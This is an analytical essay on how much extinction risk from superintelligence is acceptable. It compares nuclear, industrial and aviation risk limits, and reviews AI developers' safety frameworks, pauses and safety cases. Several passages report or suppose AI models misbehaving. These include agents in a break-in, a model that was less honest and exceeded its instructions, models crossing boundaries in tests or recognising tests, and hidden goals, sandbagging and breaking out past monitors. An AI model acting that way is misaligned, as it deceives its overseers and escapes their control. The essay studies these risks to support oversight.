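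The harms depend heavily on the kind of pause. Bostrom is most comfortable with one in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but present leads last only a few months. Government moratoriums and international bans can last longer, but they bring more of the dangers he lists. He also describes an intermediate option, in which the United States and China agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest data centres are idle. Such an agreement would need less policing than a permanent ban and be easier to end, but it would have to be renewed repeatedly if Lifland is right that making superintelligence safe will take many years.

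## How much risk do other dangerous technologies permit?

Governments let chemical plants, nuclear reactors and airliners operate even though each could kill people who never agreed to the risk. Regulators therefore had to decide what probability of such deaths to allow, and many set numerical limits. These limits show how much risk public authorities have tolerated when they could not eliminate a danger, although regulators did not have extinction in mind when they set them.

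### The risk to one person

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions in its 2001 policy statement, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. A risk in the top region is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity causing it must stop unless its operator can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to continue. Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and HSE rarely asks for more precautions. A risk in the middle region is tolerable if the operator has assessed it properly, reviews it from time to time and keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable.

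HSE puts the upper boundary for the annual risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. The lower boundary is 1 in a million for both. These boundaries are guidelines, and most industries stay far below the upper ones. In the late 1990s, for example, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year.

This scheme combines two of the meanings of "acceptable". A fixed upper limit on risk protects each person, however much others stand to gain. Below that limit, the operator may weigh the cost of precautions against their benefits.

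The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ties its limits to dangers that people already face. Under the goals it adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average person's risk of prompt accidental death if they live within a mile of a plant, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer for people within ten miles. Americans then had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal allows an added yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes two more guidelines for the reactor. Serious damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years.

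Those last two figures differ because of doubt about what anyone could prove. When the NRC's advisory committee drew up trial goals in 1980, it thought that earthquakes, sabotage and simultaneous failures would make it difficult to show with very high confidence that fuel would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years. It therefore set separate goals for preventing a meltdown and for containing one. If a core melts once in 10,000 years and the containment around it fails one time in a hundred, a large release happens once in a million years, and the operator has to prove only two fairly modest claims. But multiplying the two rates understates the risk if whatever melts the core also breaks the containment. A superintelligence that wanted to escape would be a common cause of this kind, because it could look for a way through every barrier at once.

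Civil aviation has the strictest of the well-known limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that, under American rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a passenger who spent a whole year in the air would face a risk of about 1 in 114,000 of such a failure.

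Agreement between regulators on a risk limit is weaker evidence that the limit is right than it would be if each had worked it out independently. Koessler and colleagues find that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why one in a million a year is so common. Few have set a limit by systematically comparing costs and benefits. The limits are conventions, though societies have lived with them for decades, which is some reason to take them seriously.

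### Many deaths at once

A limit on individual risk doesn't reflect how many people could die in the same accident. If a thousand people living near a plant each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of being killed by it, accidents might kill them one at a time or all at once. Regulators usually treat the risk of many people dying together separately, as "societal risk", and many describe it with a curve that plots the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N.

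HSE gives one point for such a curve. It regards an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure goes back to a group of installations on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, whose risks Parliament discussed and ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. To extend the curve, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a guide to assessing major chemical sites that the agency has since withdrawn, assumed that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. An accident that kills ten times as many people must then be ten times rarer:

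F(N) = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N per year.

For 500 deaths, the limit is once in 50,000 years. For eight billion, it is

0.01 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000000000125 per year,

or once in 800 billion years, which is nearly 60 times the age of the universe.

The Dutch nuclear regulator's curve gives an even stranger result. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulator requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times rarer. That formula would allow an accident that killed everyone about once in 6 × 10²² years. Regulators disagree even about accidents of a size that has occurred. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the highest frequency they accept ranges from once in a million years to once in 100 billion.

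Nobody designed these curves for extinction. HSE says that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It is even less likely to suit extinction, which would kill 160 million times as many people as the accident it describes. A curve that falls in proportion to deaths also gives every death the same weight, so it leaves out future generations and the loss of everyone who could rebuild. Those losses would be a reason for an even stricter limit, but a limit of once in 800 billion years is already too strict to be useful. Asteroids as large as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs strike the Earth perhaps once in 100 million years, so the natural risk is already several thousand times the limit. Developers also couldn't show that they had met the limit, because the chance of a flaw in their argument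 would be far larger than the limit itself.

### The duty to keep reducing a risk

When a risk is below the upper limit but still in the tolerable region, British operators must keep reducing it until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The withdrawn HSE guide frames this duty as two questions for operators, which are what more they can do to reduce the risks and why they have not done it.

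Inspectors in 2008 valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million when comparing costs with benefits. The closer a risk is to the upper limit, the more an operator has to spend to reduce it, and HSE's guide mentions a suggestion that this should rise to ten times the value of the benefit. A precaution expected to save one life could then be compulsory at any price up to £16.5 million.

If we apply the same values to superintelligence, even tiny improvements in safety are worth a great deal. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save an average of 8,000 lives, so a developer would have to adopt any measure that achieved this for less than £13 billion, even without a multiplier. Using a British value for the whole world is crude, and no society could spend so much on every small gain. Still, to meet the duty, a developer would have to explain why it left out each precaution,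 not just say that it spends heavily on safety. OpenAI would have found that hard after the Hugging Face break-in, because it had monitors that could probably have caught the agents but was not running them. Delay is harder to fit into the scheme, because its harms would include the deaths of people whom a successful launch might have saved.

Koessler and colleagues cite complaints that the duty is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing the American version, "as low as reasonably achievable", from its radiation protection rules. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) quotes the Commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that its radiation dose limits would stay the same, although the proposal would raise the limits for effluent. Zhang's *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026) reports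 that the agency would keep its scientific model of radiation risk, which an executive order had criticised. So the NRC intends to keep fixed limits even though it wants to drop the open-ended duty.

### How far away a 1% or 10% risk is

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed that AI developers should have to show that the risk of human extinction is below one in 100 million a year. With eight billion people alive, that would still allow an average of 80 deaths a year. The proposal is one expert's judgement and not a regulation, but it falls between two standards that are plainly wrong for extinction. The 1 in 10,000 limit for an individual is too lax, because it would allow an average of 800,000 deaths a year if it applied to everyone at once, and the stretched industrial curve is too strict to be useful.

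The table below shows by what factor a launch would exceed each limit if it had a 1% or 10% chance of killing everyone within a year.

| Limit | Highest yearly risk | A 1% risk is too high by a factor of | A 10% risk is too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| HSE, death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| NRC, serious core damage | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
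| Aviation, a year of non-stop flying | 1 in 114,000 | 1,140 | 11,400 |
| HSE, "broadly acceptable" | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| NRC, large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Russell, extinction from AI | 1 in 100 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| Industrial curve stretched to eight billion deaths | 1 in 800 billion | 8 billion | 80 billion |

The rows do not all measure the same harm. A damaged core usually kills nobody, so comparing AI with core damage is lenient toward AI. The limits on individual risk are the most useful here because they need no extrapolation. A risk of extinction is also a risk of death for every member of the public.

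These limits apply every year, whereas humanity would launch a superintelligence once. Spread over ten years, a 10% risk would be about 1% a year, which is still a hundred times the limit for the public. The fairest comparison is over a whole lifetime. Someone exposed to a risk of 1 in 10,000 every year for 80 years would have a total risk of 0.8%. A single launch with a 1% risk would exceed that total, and one with a 10% risk would be more than twelve times as high.

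### Igniting the atmosphere

Scientists have had to judge before whether a technology might end the world. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American atomic bomb, suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that spread around the globe. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that this would not happen. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later examined the problem in more detail.

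Fusion can spread through the air only if it releases energy faster than the air loses it. The three physicists found that at any temperature, the air would lose more energy to radiation than it gained from fusion, so the reaction would die out. But as Häggström notes, they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

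Häggström concludes that the project went ahead with its first test, Trinity, in July 1945 even though the question was not settled. This is probably fair, but the report is dated 1946, so the people who approved the test can't have read its closing sentence, though they may have known of the doubts behind it.

The project's leaders decided in wartime secrecy and do not seem to have set a formal limit on the risk. Arthur Compton, who directed part of the work, may have had his own limit. According to an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Given the world's population in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe later rejected the story and said that the physics had ruled out ignition entirely, so there was no probability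 to weigh.

### The collider reviews

In 1999 critics feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State might create a black hole, cause empty space to collapse into a different state, or produce "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate, and they concluded that the machine was safe. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, held similar reviews of its more powerful Large Hadron Collider in 2003 and 2008.

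The reviewers relied on theory, but also on the fact that the Earth and the Moon have survived billions of years of cosmic rays, which often hit them with more energy than a collider can produce. CERN estimates that the collisions on Earth alone are equivalent to at least 100,000 times the collider's whole research programme.

This argument had a gap, because particles created by cosmic rays usually keep moving at great speed and might pass through the Earth before doing any harm, while a collider could create slow ones that stay. CERN's physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such fast particles. Astronomers can see very old stars of these kinds, so the collisions have evidently not destroyed them. Distant stars are also better evidence than the Earth because, if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it.

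The laboratories chose the reviewers and made the decision themselves, and neither laboratory announced in advance how small the risk had to be. One group of theorists calculated an upper bound of about 1 in 50 million for the strangelet danger over ten years at Brookhaven. Per year, that is five times lower than Russell's limit for AI, but with six billion people alive, it still allowed for up to 120 expected deaths over the ten years. The physicist Adrian Kent argued in 2004 that people should agree on acceptable bounds before such experiments, and that experts with no stake in the result should take part. His criticism of the procedure still applies even though the collider proved harmless.

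The danger from superintelligence is harder to bound than the danger in either of these cases. The physicists could calculate an upper limit using well-tested laws that applied to the new explosion or collision as much as to earlier ones. Developers have no theory for predicting which goals a training process will produce. They also have no evidence from nature to draw on, since no superintelligence has ever existed. Nor can they assume that a model will behave the same way when nobody is testing it, as the physicists could with nitrogen nuclei.

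In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about as much energy as six million tons of TNT. It released the equivalent of fifteen million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The mistake did not threaten the atmosphere, but some of the best physicists in the world made it in their own field. Developers of superintelligence should allow for larger mistakes.

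OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a model it released in 2023, reminds Häggström of the Trinity report. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and added that further research was needed. The judgement was sound, and GPT-4 did neither. But the judgement rested on tests of one model's abilities rather than on a law of physics, so it gave no assurance about the next model.

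### How risk adds up over releases

The Trinity test was only the first nuclear explosion, but once the physics had ruled out ignition, later tests of similar bombs did not reopen the question. A new AI model does, because it has new abilities and perhaps new goals. If each release has a probability p of ending in extinction, and the risks are independent, the chance that humanity survives n releases is

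(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 35 releases mentioned earlier for a 2% risk come from this formula, since 0.98³⁵ is 49.3%. Other risks give very different numbers.

| Risk per release | Releases before survival falls below half |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 |
| 2% | 35 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 693 |
| One in a million | About 693,000 |

With several companies each releasing a few models a year, the world could get through 35 releases in well under a decade.

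Risks add up in other industries too, but the consequences are bearable. The world has about 440 power reactors. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious core damage a year, there will be one such accident about every 23 years. That is roughly what has happened, with Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Each accident was terrible for the industry or for the people nearby, but most of humanity was never in danger, and engineers could apply the lessons to the remaining plants. A limit on the risk per reactor makes sense under these conditions, but a limit per AI model does not if humanity could not recover from a single failure.

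The alternative is to limit the total risk and divide it among the sources. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. As Koessler and colleagues explain, the regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is close to the sum of the old limits. If governments adopted Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year and developers released 20 advanced models that year, each model's equal share would be only 1 in 2 billion.

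The formula can also understate the danger, because it treats the risk as constant. If the first model has a risk of 0.1% and the risk doubles with each more capable successor, humanity would have an 88% chance of getting through the first seven releases. After seven safe releases, people might well conclude that the early warnings were exaggerated, even though the chance of getting through the next three would be below a third.

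### Do these limits suit superintelligence?

A defender of going ahead with superintelligence can reasonably say that industrial risk limits were never meant for a gain as large as curing most diseases, which superintelligence might do. People who live near a chemical plant get jobs and cheaper goods from it, and it would be foolish of them to risk much for that. HSE lists similar gains among the benefits for which people tolerate risks, including employment, convenience, lower costs, and supplies of electricity, food and water. Nobody applies a limit of 1 in 10,000 to heart surgery. HSE also estimates that people already run a risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so a single 1% risk would be no worse than the risk from one more average year.

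HSE accepts that emergency services may have to briefly run an otherwise intolerable risk to save lives. Bostrom's comparison with surgery implies that humanity is in the same position.

Benefits can also raise the limit itself. Koessler and colleagues argue that when regulators say benefits cannot excuse an unacceptable risk, they are talking about applying a limit, and that they should consider benefits when they set one. Regulators set the limit for shipping by applying aviation's ratio of risk to benefit, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. If superintelligence were worth a thousand times as much to each person as an ordinary industry, the same method would raise the public limit from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 10 a year. So we cannot use the existing limits to refute someone who puts the benefits high enough.

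They do put the burden of proof on that person. The thousandfold benefit would have to be real, go to the people who bear the risk, and be unavailable by safer means. The rescue exception also covers little of the case. Firefighters are trained, know what they are entering and mostly risk their own lives, while a developer would be risking everyone's. It also matters who sets the higher limit. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, which have reason to decide afterwards that whatever risk they took was acceptable. The public may want a stricter limit than the averages suggest. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure activities, even though few people had died doing them, as HSE points out.

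A second objection is that these limits depend on records of failure. Engineers can aim for one in a billion per flight-hour because they know from long experience how often pumps, sensors and engines break. No one has such data for superintelligence, so a developer could never show that its system met such a limit, and demanding proof would amount to a ban. The early nuclear industry did not have to meet that standard. According to the NRC's history, nobody had a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975, when utilities had already been running reactors for years.

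But regulators in those years responded to their ignorance by assuming pessimistic versions of the accidents they could think of, and by requiring containment and distance from the public to limit the harm. HSE similarly advises assuming a credible bad case for new hazards and demanding stricter precautions as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible. A reactor holds a known amount of radioactive material, so engineers could work out roughly how bad the worst accident would be and plan for it. With superintelligence, the credible worst case is extinction, and building it far from people would not protect them.

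An unaligned superintelligence would also resemble a saboteur more than a faulty valve, and nuclear regulators never found a way to estimate the probability of sabotage. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, but it still said it would do everything necessary to keep that risk very low.

HSE has one test that requires no probability estimate. It considers a ban when a danger is so great and so hard to control that nobody could be confident the precautions would work. Very few things have failed this test. One is 2-naphthylamine, a powerful carcinogen that vaporises easily, which Britain banned in 1967. A superintelligence with unknown abilities and goals would seem to fail it too, since its makers would not know what their precautions had to withstand. However, the ban on 2-naphthylamine has lasted partly because manufacturers have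 safer alternatives. Whether the same reasoning supports banning superintelligence depends on how much of its promised benefit people could get from systems they know how to control.

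## What must AI developers show today before they go ahead?

The leading AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much risk their systems may pose, whereas regulators decide this for reactors and airliners. The developers set out these decisions in policies usually called safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and twelve developers have since published a framework.

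### How a safety framework works

A framework links what a model can do to what its developer must do about it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It sets two capability thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. The table shows how the process applies to Astra's hacking ability.

| Step | What the company does | Astra's hacking ability |
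|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Describes in advance an ability that calls for stronger safeguards | Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance |
| Test | Checks whether the model has the ability | OpenAI "cannot rule out" the ability on 7 August 2026 and confirms it by 1 September |
| Safeguard | Adds the protections that the threshold requires | Protections during development as well as before release |
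| Decision | Releases the model, limits it or holds it back | Limited release on 3 September |

An internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

OpenAI tracks a danger in this way only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. When it revised the framework in 2025, it decided that several worrying abilities did not yet meet these criteria, such as a model acting alone for long periods, underperforming on purpose, copying itself or undermining safeguards. It listed them for further research instead. That decision is understandable, because nobody can set a useful threshold for something they can't test. But these abilities would matter a great deal in a superintelligence with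 unknown goals, and the strictest part of the framework does not cover them because people understand them too poorly.

### Severity without probability

A limit on risk has to specify both the severity of a harm and its maximum acceptable probability. OpenAI specifies only the severity. Its *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but OpenAI does not say whether a 1 in 100 chance would be low enough or whether it would have to be 1 in a million.

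Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked for such limits in all twelve frameworks. They based 65 criteria on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, and scored each framework from 0 to 100% on every criterion. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%.

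Companies scored even lower on stating how much risk they would accept. Meta got 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and most of the others scored below 10%. Most companies describe the harm they want to prevent, some quite precisely.

| Company | Harm it wants to prevent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| xAI | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
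| Meta | A list of specific outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", which it does not define |

None of the twelve frameworks combines severity with a probability, and none describes a process for deciding how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind explicitly sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment because it regards its thresholds for that danger as exploratory. xAI's figures cover misuse by people but not loss of control. The frameworks' safeguards are also weakest on loss of control, with a median score of 6% for processes that would show a possibly misaligned model to be safe.

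Stelling and colleagues scored published commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised, so a low score doesn't prove that a company behaves recklessly. xAI, for example, promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report. The draft of its framework had contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in hacking tests, but the final version left them out. The researchers also deliberately used a demanding standard, based on industries with decades of practice. Still, most companies could score much higher without devising new commitments, since a company that adopted the best existing one on every point would have scored 54%.

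*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains why capability thresholds cannot simply replace a limit on risk. The danger from a model that can write computer viruses also depends on who can use it and how well their targets defend themselves. A company could stay below every threshold while the danger grew because criminals became better organised. Companies also often leave out a safety margin, which would trigger safeguards early in case their tests missed something.

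Many developers estimate only a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond some baseline, but they use different baselines, including their own last model and their competitors' models. Suppose each company allows itself 10% more risk than the riskiest model already on the market. After ten such releases, the permitted risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start, even though each increase was small. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect. They also find that companies rarely say how they would combine separate risks. A model with a 1% risk in each of three independent areas carries a total risk of almost 3%, which might be unacceptable even if each 1% risk is acceptable.

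### Would a numerical limit help?

Koessler and colleagues argue that AI developers should start setting risk thresholds, which state the highest acceptable probability and severity of harm. These thresholds would limit harm itself, which is what the public cares about, rather than test scores. Companies could apply the same limit to different dangers, whereas today their thresholds for hacking and biology might allow very different amounts of risk without anybody noticing. Setting a limit in advance also leaves a company less room for excuses later and makes it easier for others to insist that it act on its own risk estimates. Because a limit does not prescribe particular safeguards, developers can adopt better ones as they find them.

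The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents, and companies know what their models can do but not what terrorists are planning, while governments know more about the terrorists than the models. A limit on risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest making this harder by asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the result. Critics add that AI has too many uses for anyone to foresee all the consequences, and that people disagree about how much to value lives, future generations and caution. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which harms count, and that companies already make these value judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

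They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve. For now, a company should mainly use its limit on risk to work out where its capability thresholds belong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society would accept at most one extra biological attack in 1,000 years. Twenty groups a year want to carry one out, and half of them would use the model. If the model raises a group's chance of success by s, the expected number of extra attacks per year is

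20 × 0.5 × s = 10s.

This stays below 1 in 1,000 only if s is below 1 in 10,000, so the capability threshold should be 1 in 10,000. If safeguards reliably blocked nine in ten attempts, the company could allow a model that raised the chance by up to 1 in 1,000.

The method works because people can at least argue about how many groups there are and what stops them. A superintelligence that pursued its own goals would need no such group, and nobody has comparable figures for how often it would try to do harm or what would stop it. Koessler and colleagues' proposal is therefore much more useful for managing the risk of misuse than the risk of loss of control. A stated limit would still have some value for loss of control. A developer that had to state that it would accept a 1% chance of extinction would have to defend that number in public, and people would notice if it later rose to 2%.

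### One model released, another withheld

OpenAI's decisions in the autumn of 2026 show the uses and limits of its framework. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company paused some work and slowed Astra's development when it announced that the model might have reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described plans to secure the company's research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and do more alignment research.

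According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), OpenAI then released the model with its hacking abilities limited to defensive work. It planned to open the more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems. So "Critical" means only that a model needs the strongest safeguards, not that it is too dangerous to release.

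That can be a reasonable policy. Defenders need to find flaws before attackers do, and a company can check who its customers are. In November OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated as highly severe. Mozilla had begun to release fixes. The model had also helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet.

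By contrast, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed its instructions. Neither fault falls under a capability threshold, and OpenAI's framework does not track such behaviour in the same way as hacking or weapons. The decision is encouraging because it shows that OpenAI will act on evidence about how a model tends to behave as well as what it can do. But the company was comparing the model with its predecessor and had no published limit on how much deception is acceptable. Altman, quoted by thezvi, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, since users would not have liked the model.

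That commercial reason is fortunate, but it may not always apply. Although a model that lied to its users would sell badly, a model could sell very well if it served its users perfectly while hiding its goals from its makers.

OpenAI now tests for some of this behaviour directly. It tested GPT-6 Cyber on a version of the ExploitGym hacking test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that the model crossed its boundaries in under 1% of cases, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. That is a real improvement if the results carry over to ordinary use, but OpenAI doubts they will because the model may recognise the test. Even a rate of 0.5% would mean 500 violations in 100,000 tasks. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the violations are, and even one violation by a superintelligence might be too many.

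### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise more than most of its rivals. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that Stelling and colleagues scored committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic scored 50% on commitments to halt development, tying with OpenAI, Meta and xAI for the highest score.

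In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published plans for improving safety and on regular reports about risk.

Anthropic argues, in effect, that if it stopped, less careful developers would carry on. Under its old policy, it had already reserved the right to lower its own requirements if a rival built a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI has a similar clause, which it may use only if overall risk does not rise. Defenders of the change can say that Anthropic made its real position clearer, and that a promise offers no protection if nobody expects the company to keep it.

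Critics saw it differently, and the newsletter Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses". Stelling and colleagues had warned a few months earlier that standards based on rivals' conduct could let the whole industry weaken its safeguards together. The new condition could have this effect, because nobody has a significant lead in a close race. If every company adopted it, none would have to pause, however dangerous their models were. The leader would have to stop only once it was well ahead, and it could start again when the others caught up.

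AI companies have continued to pause work voluntarily. In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models, and it resumed in October with stronger safeguards and with the models cut off from the internet. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic described as unrelated to any security incident. These costly delays suggest that the companies take the danger seriously. But each company decided for itself when to stop and what would be enough to start again. A pledge is most useful when a company would rather not keep it, and no company has yet had to keep one for long under those conditions.

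### Safety cases

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show why the system is safe. If testers find no sign of sabotage, for instance, the developer must also explain why they would have found it if there were any, so a weak test leaves the argument incomplete. Under a capability threshold, a company may go ahead unless a test finds something dangerous, which makes it easier to proceed with weak tests.

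Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model is safe for office work on computers without internet access". An argument then breaks the claim into smaller ones, each supported by evidence. The context matters because the same model might not be safe with access to a bank account.

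*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats a system as "safe enough" if it poses no unacceptable risk. A developer therefore cannot write a complete safety case without saying how much risk is unacceptable, and the frameworks do not give that number. In sketches of possible safety cases, Anthropic says that the conclusion should ideally be an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying the system. It adds that a mathematical guarantee is probably out of reach and that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages.

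Suppose a developer wants to spend a year using a superintelligence internally to design drugs, but cannot determine the system's goals. The developer claims that the chance of this causing a catastrophe is less than one in a million. It can try to support this claim in three ways.

| Argument | Possible evidence | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The system is unable to cause a catastrophe | It failed dangerous tasks in tests | A superintelligence has very broad abilities by definition |
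| It is able to, but its goals would not lead it to | It behaved well in training and tests | Several different goals fit the same record |
| Its goals might be bad, but monitors and barriers would stop it | Testers and other models failed to break out | None of them was as capable as the system |

The developer can't use the first argument, and the second fails when nobody can read the goals. Good behaviour is some evidence, but it can't bring the chance of a dangerous goal anywhere near one in a million. If the developer can defend only an estimate of 10%, the third argument has to provide almost all of the risk reduction. The barriers must then fail no more than once in 100,000 times, since 0.1 × 0.00001 is one in a million.

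It would be very hard to prove that the system's attempts to break out would succeed less than once in 100,000 tries. If n independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. The developer would therefore need around 300,000 failed attempts, each as skilful as the system's own would be. Attempts by weaker models would not count for much, and neither would attempts by the system itself if it might be holding back. Experience with other barriers cannot replace these tests, because the superintelligence might find a method no one has thought of.

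A safety case is more realistic for a weaker system. Its abilities may be limited enough for the first argument to provide some support, and other models of similar strength can test the barriers properly. The case becomes harder to make as the gap in ability between the system and its testers grows. Developers therefore have a reason to move in small steps, although past successes do not prove that the next step is safe.

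OpenAI has begun to use the method. In September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company recommended penalising models that exploit their test environments, monitoring them live, pausing a run automatically when something goes wrong and storing records where agents cannot alter them. It also wanted developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to decide how much recognition would block a run. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power was hard, because each new level of ability brings surprises. The guidelines did not cover the use of finished models. thezvi did not know whether the plan would be enough, but thought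 it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one safety review before a model could be used internally and another before it could be released to the public. The company wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depended heavily on barriers and monitoring. It thus accepted that the second argument in the table does not hold and relied on the third. To test its barriers, it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This is a good test for today's models, provided they try as hard as they can.

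### Asking for proof at each threshold

OpenAI wants other companies to accept the same burden. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They argued that without shared standards, a company that takes more care falls behind, as OpenAI did when it paused in September.

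To decide when a model has reached a threshold, they would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to each of the N pieces of text that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8, and at 1 in 4 it would have a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Perplexity is an attractive measure because it changes smoothly as models improve and does not depend on any one task.

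Using perplexity to set thresholds also has serious gaps. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model far more capable without crossing a threshold. OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, but it calculated the figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Perplexity also does not measure a model's goals.

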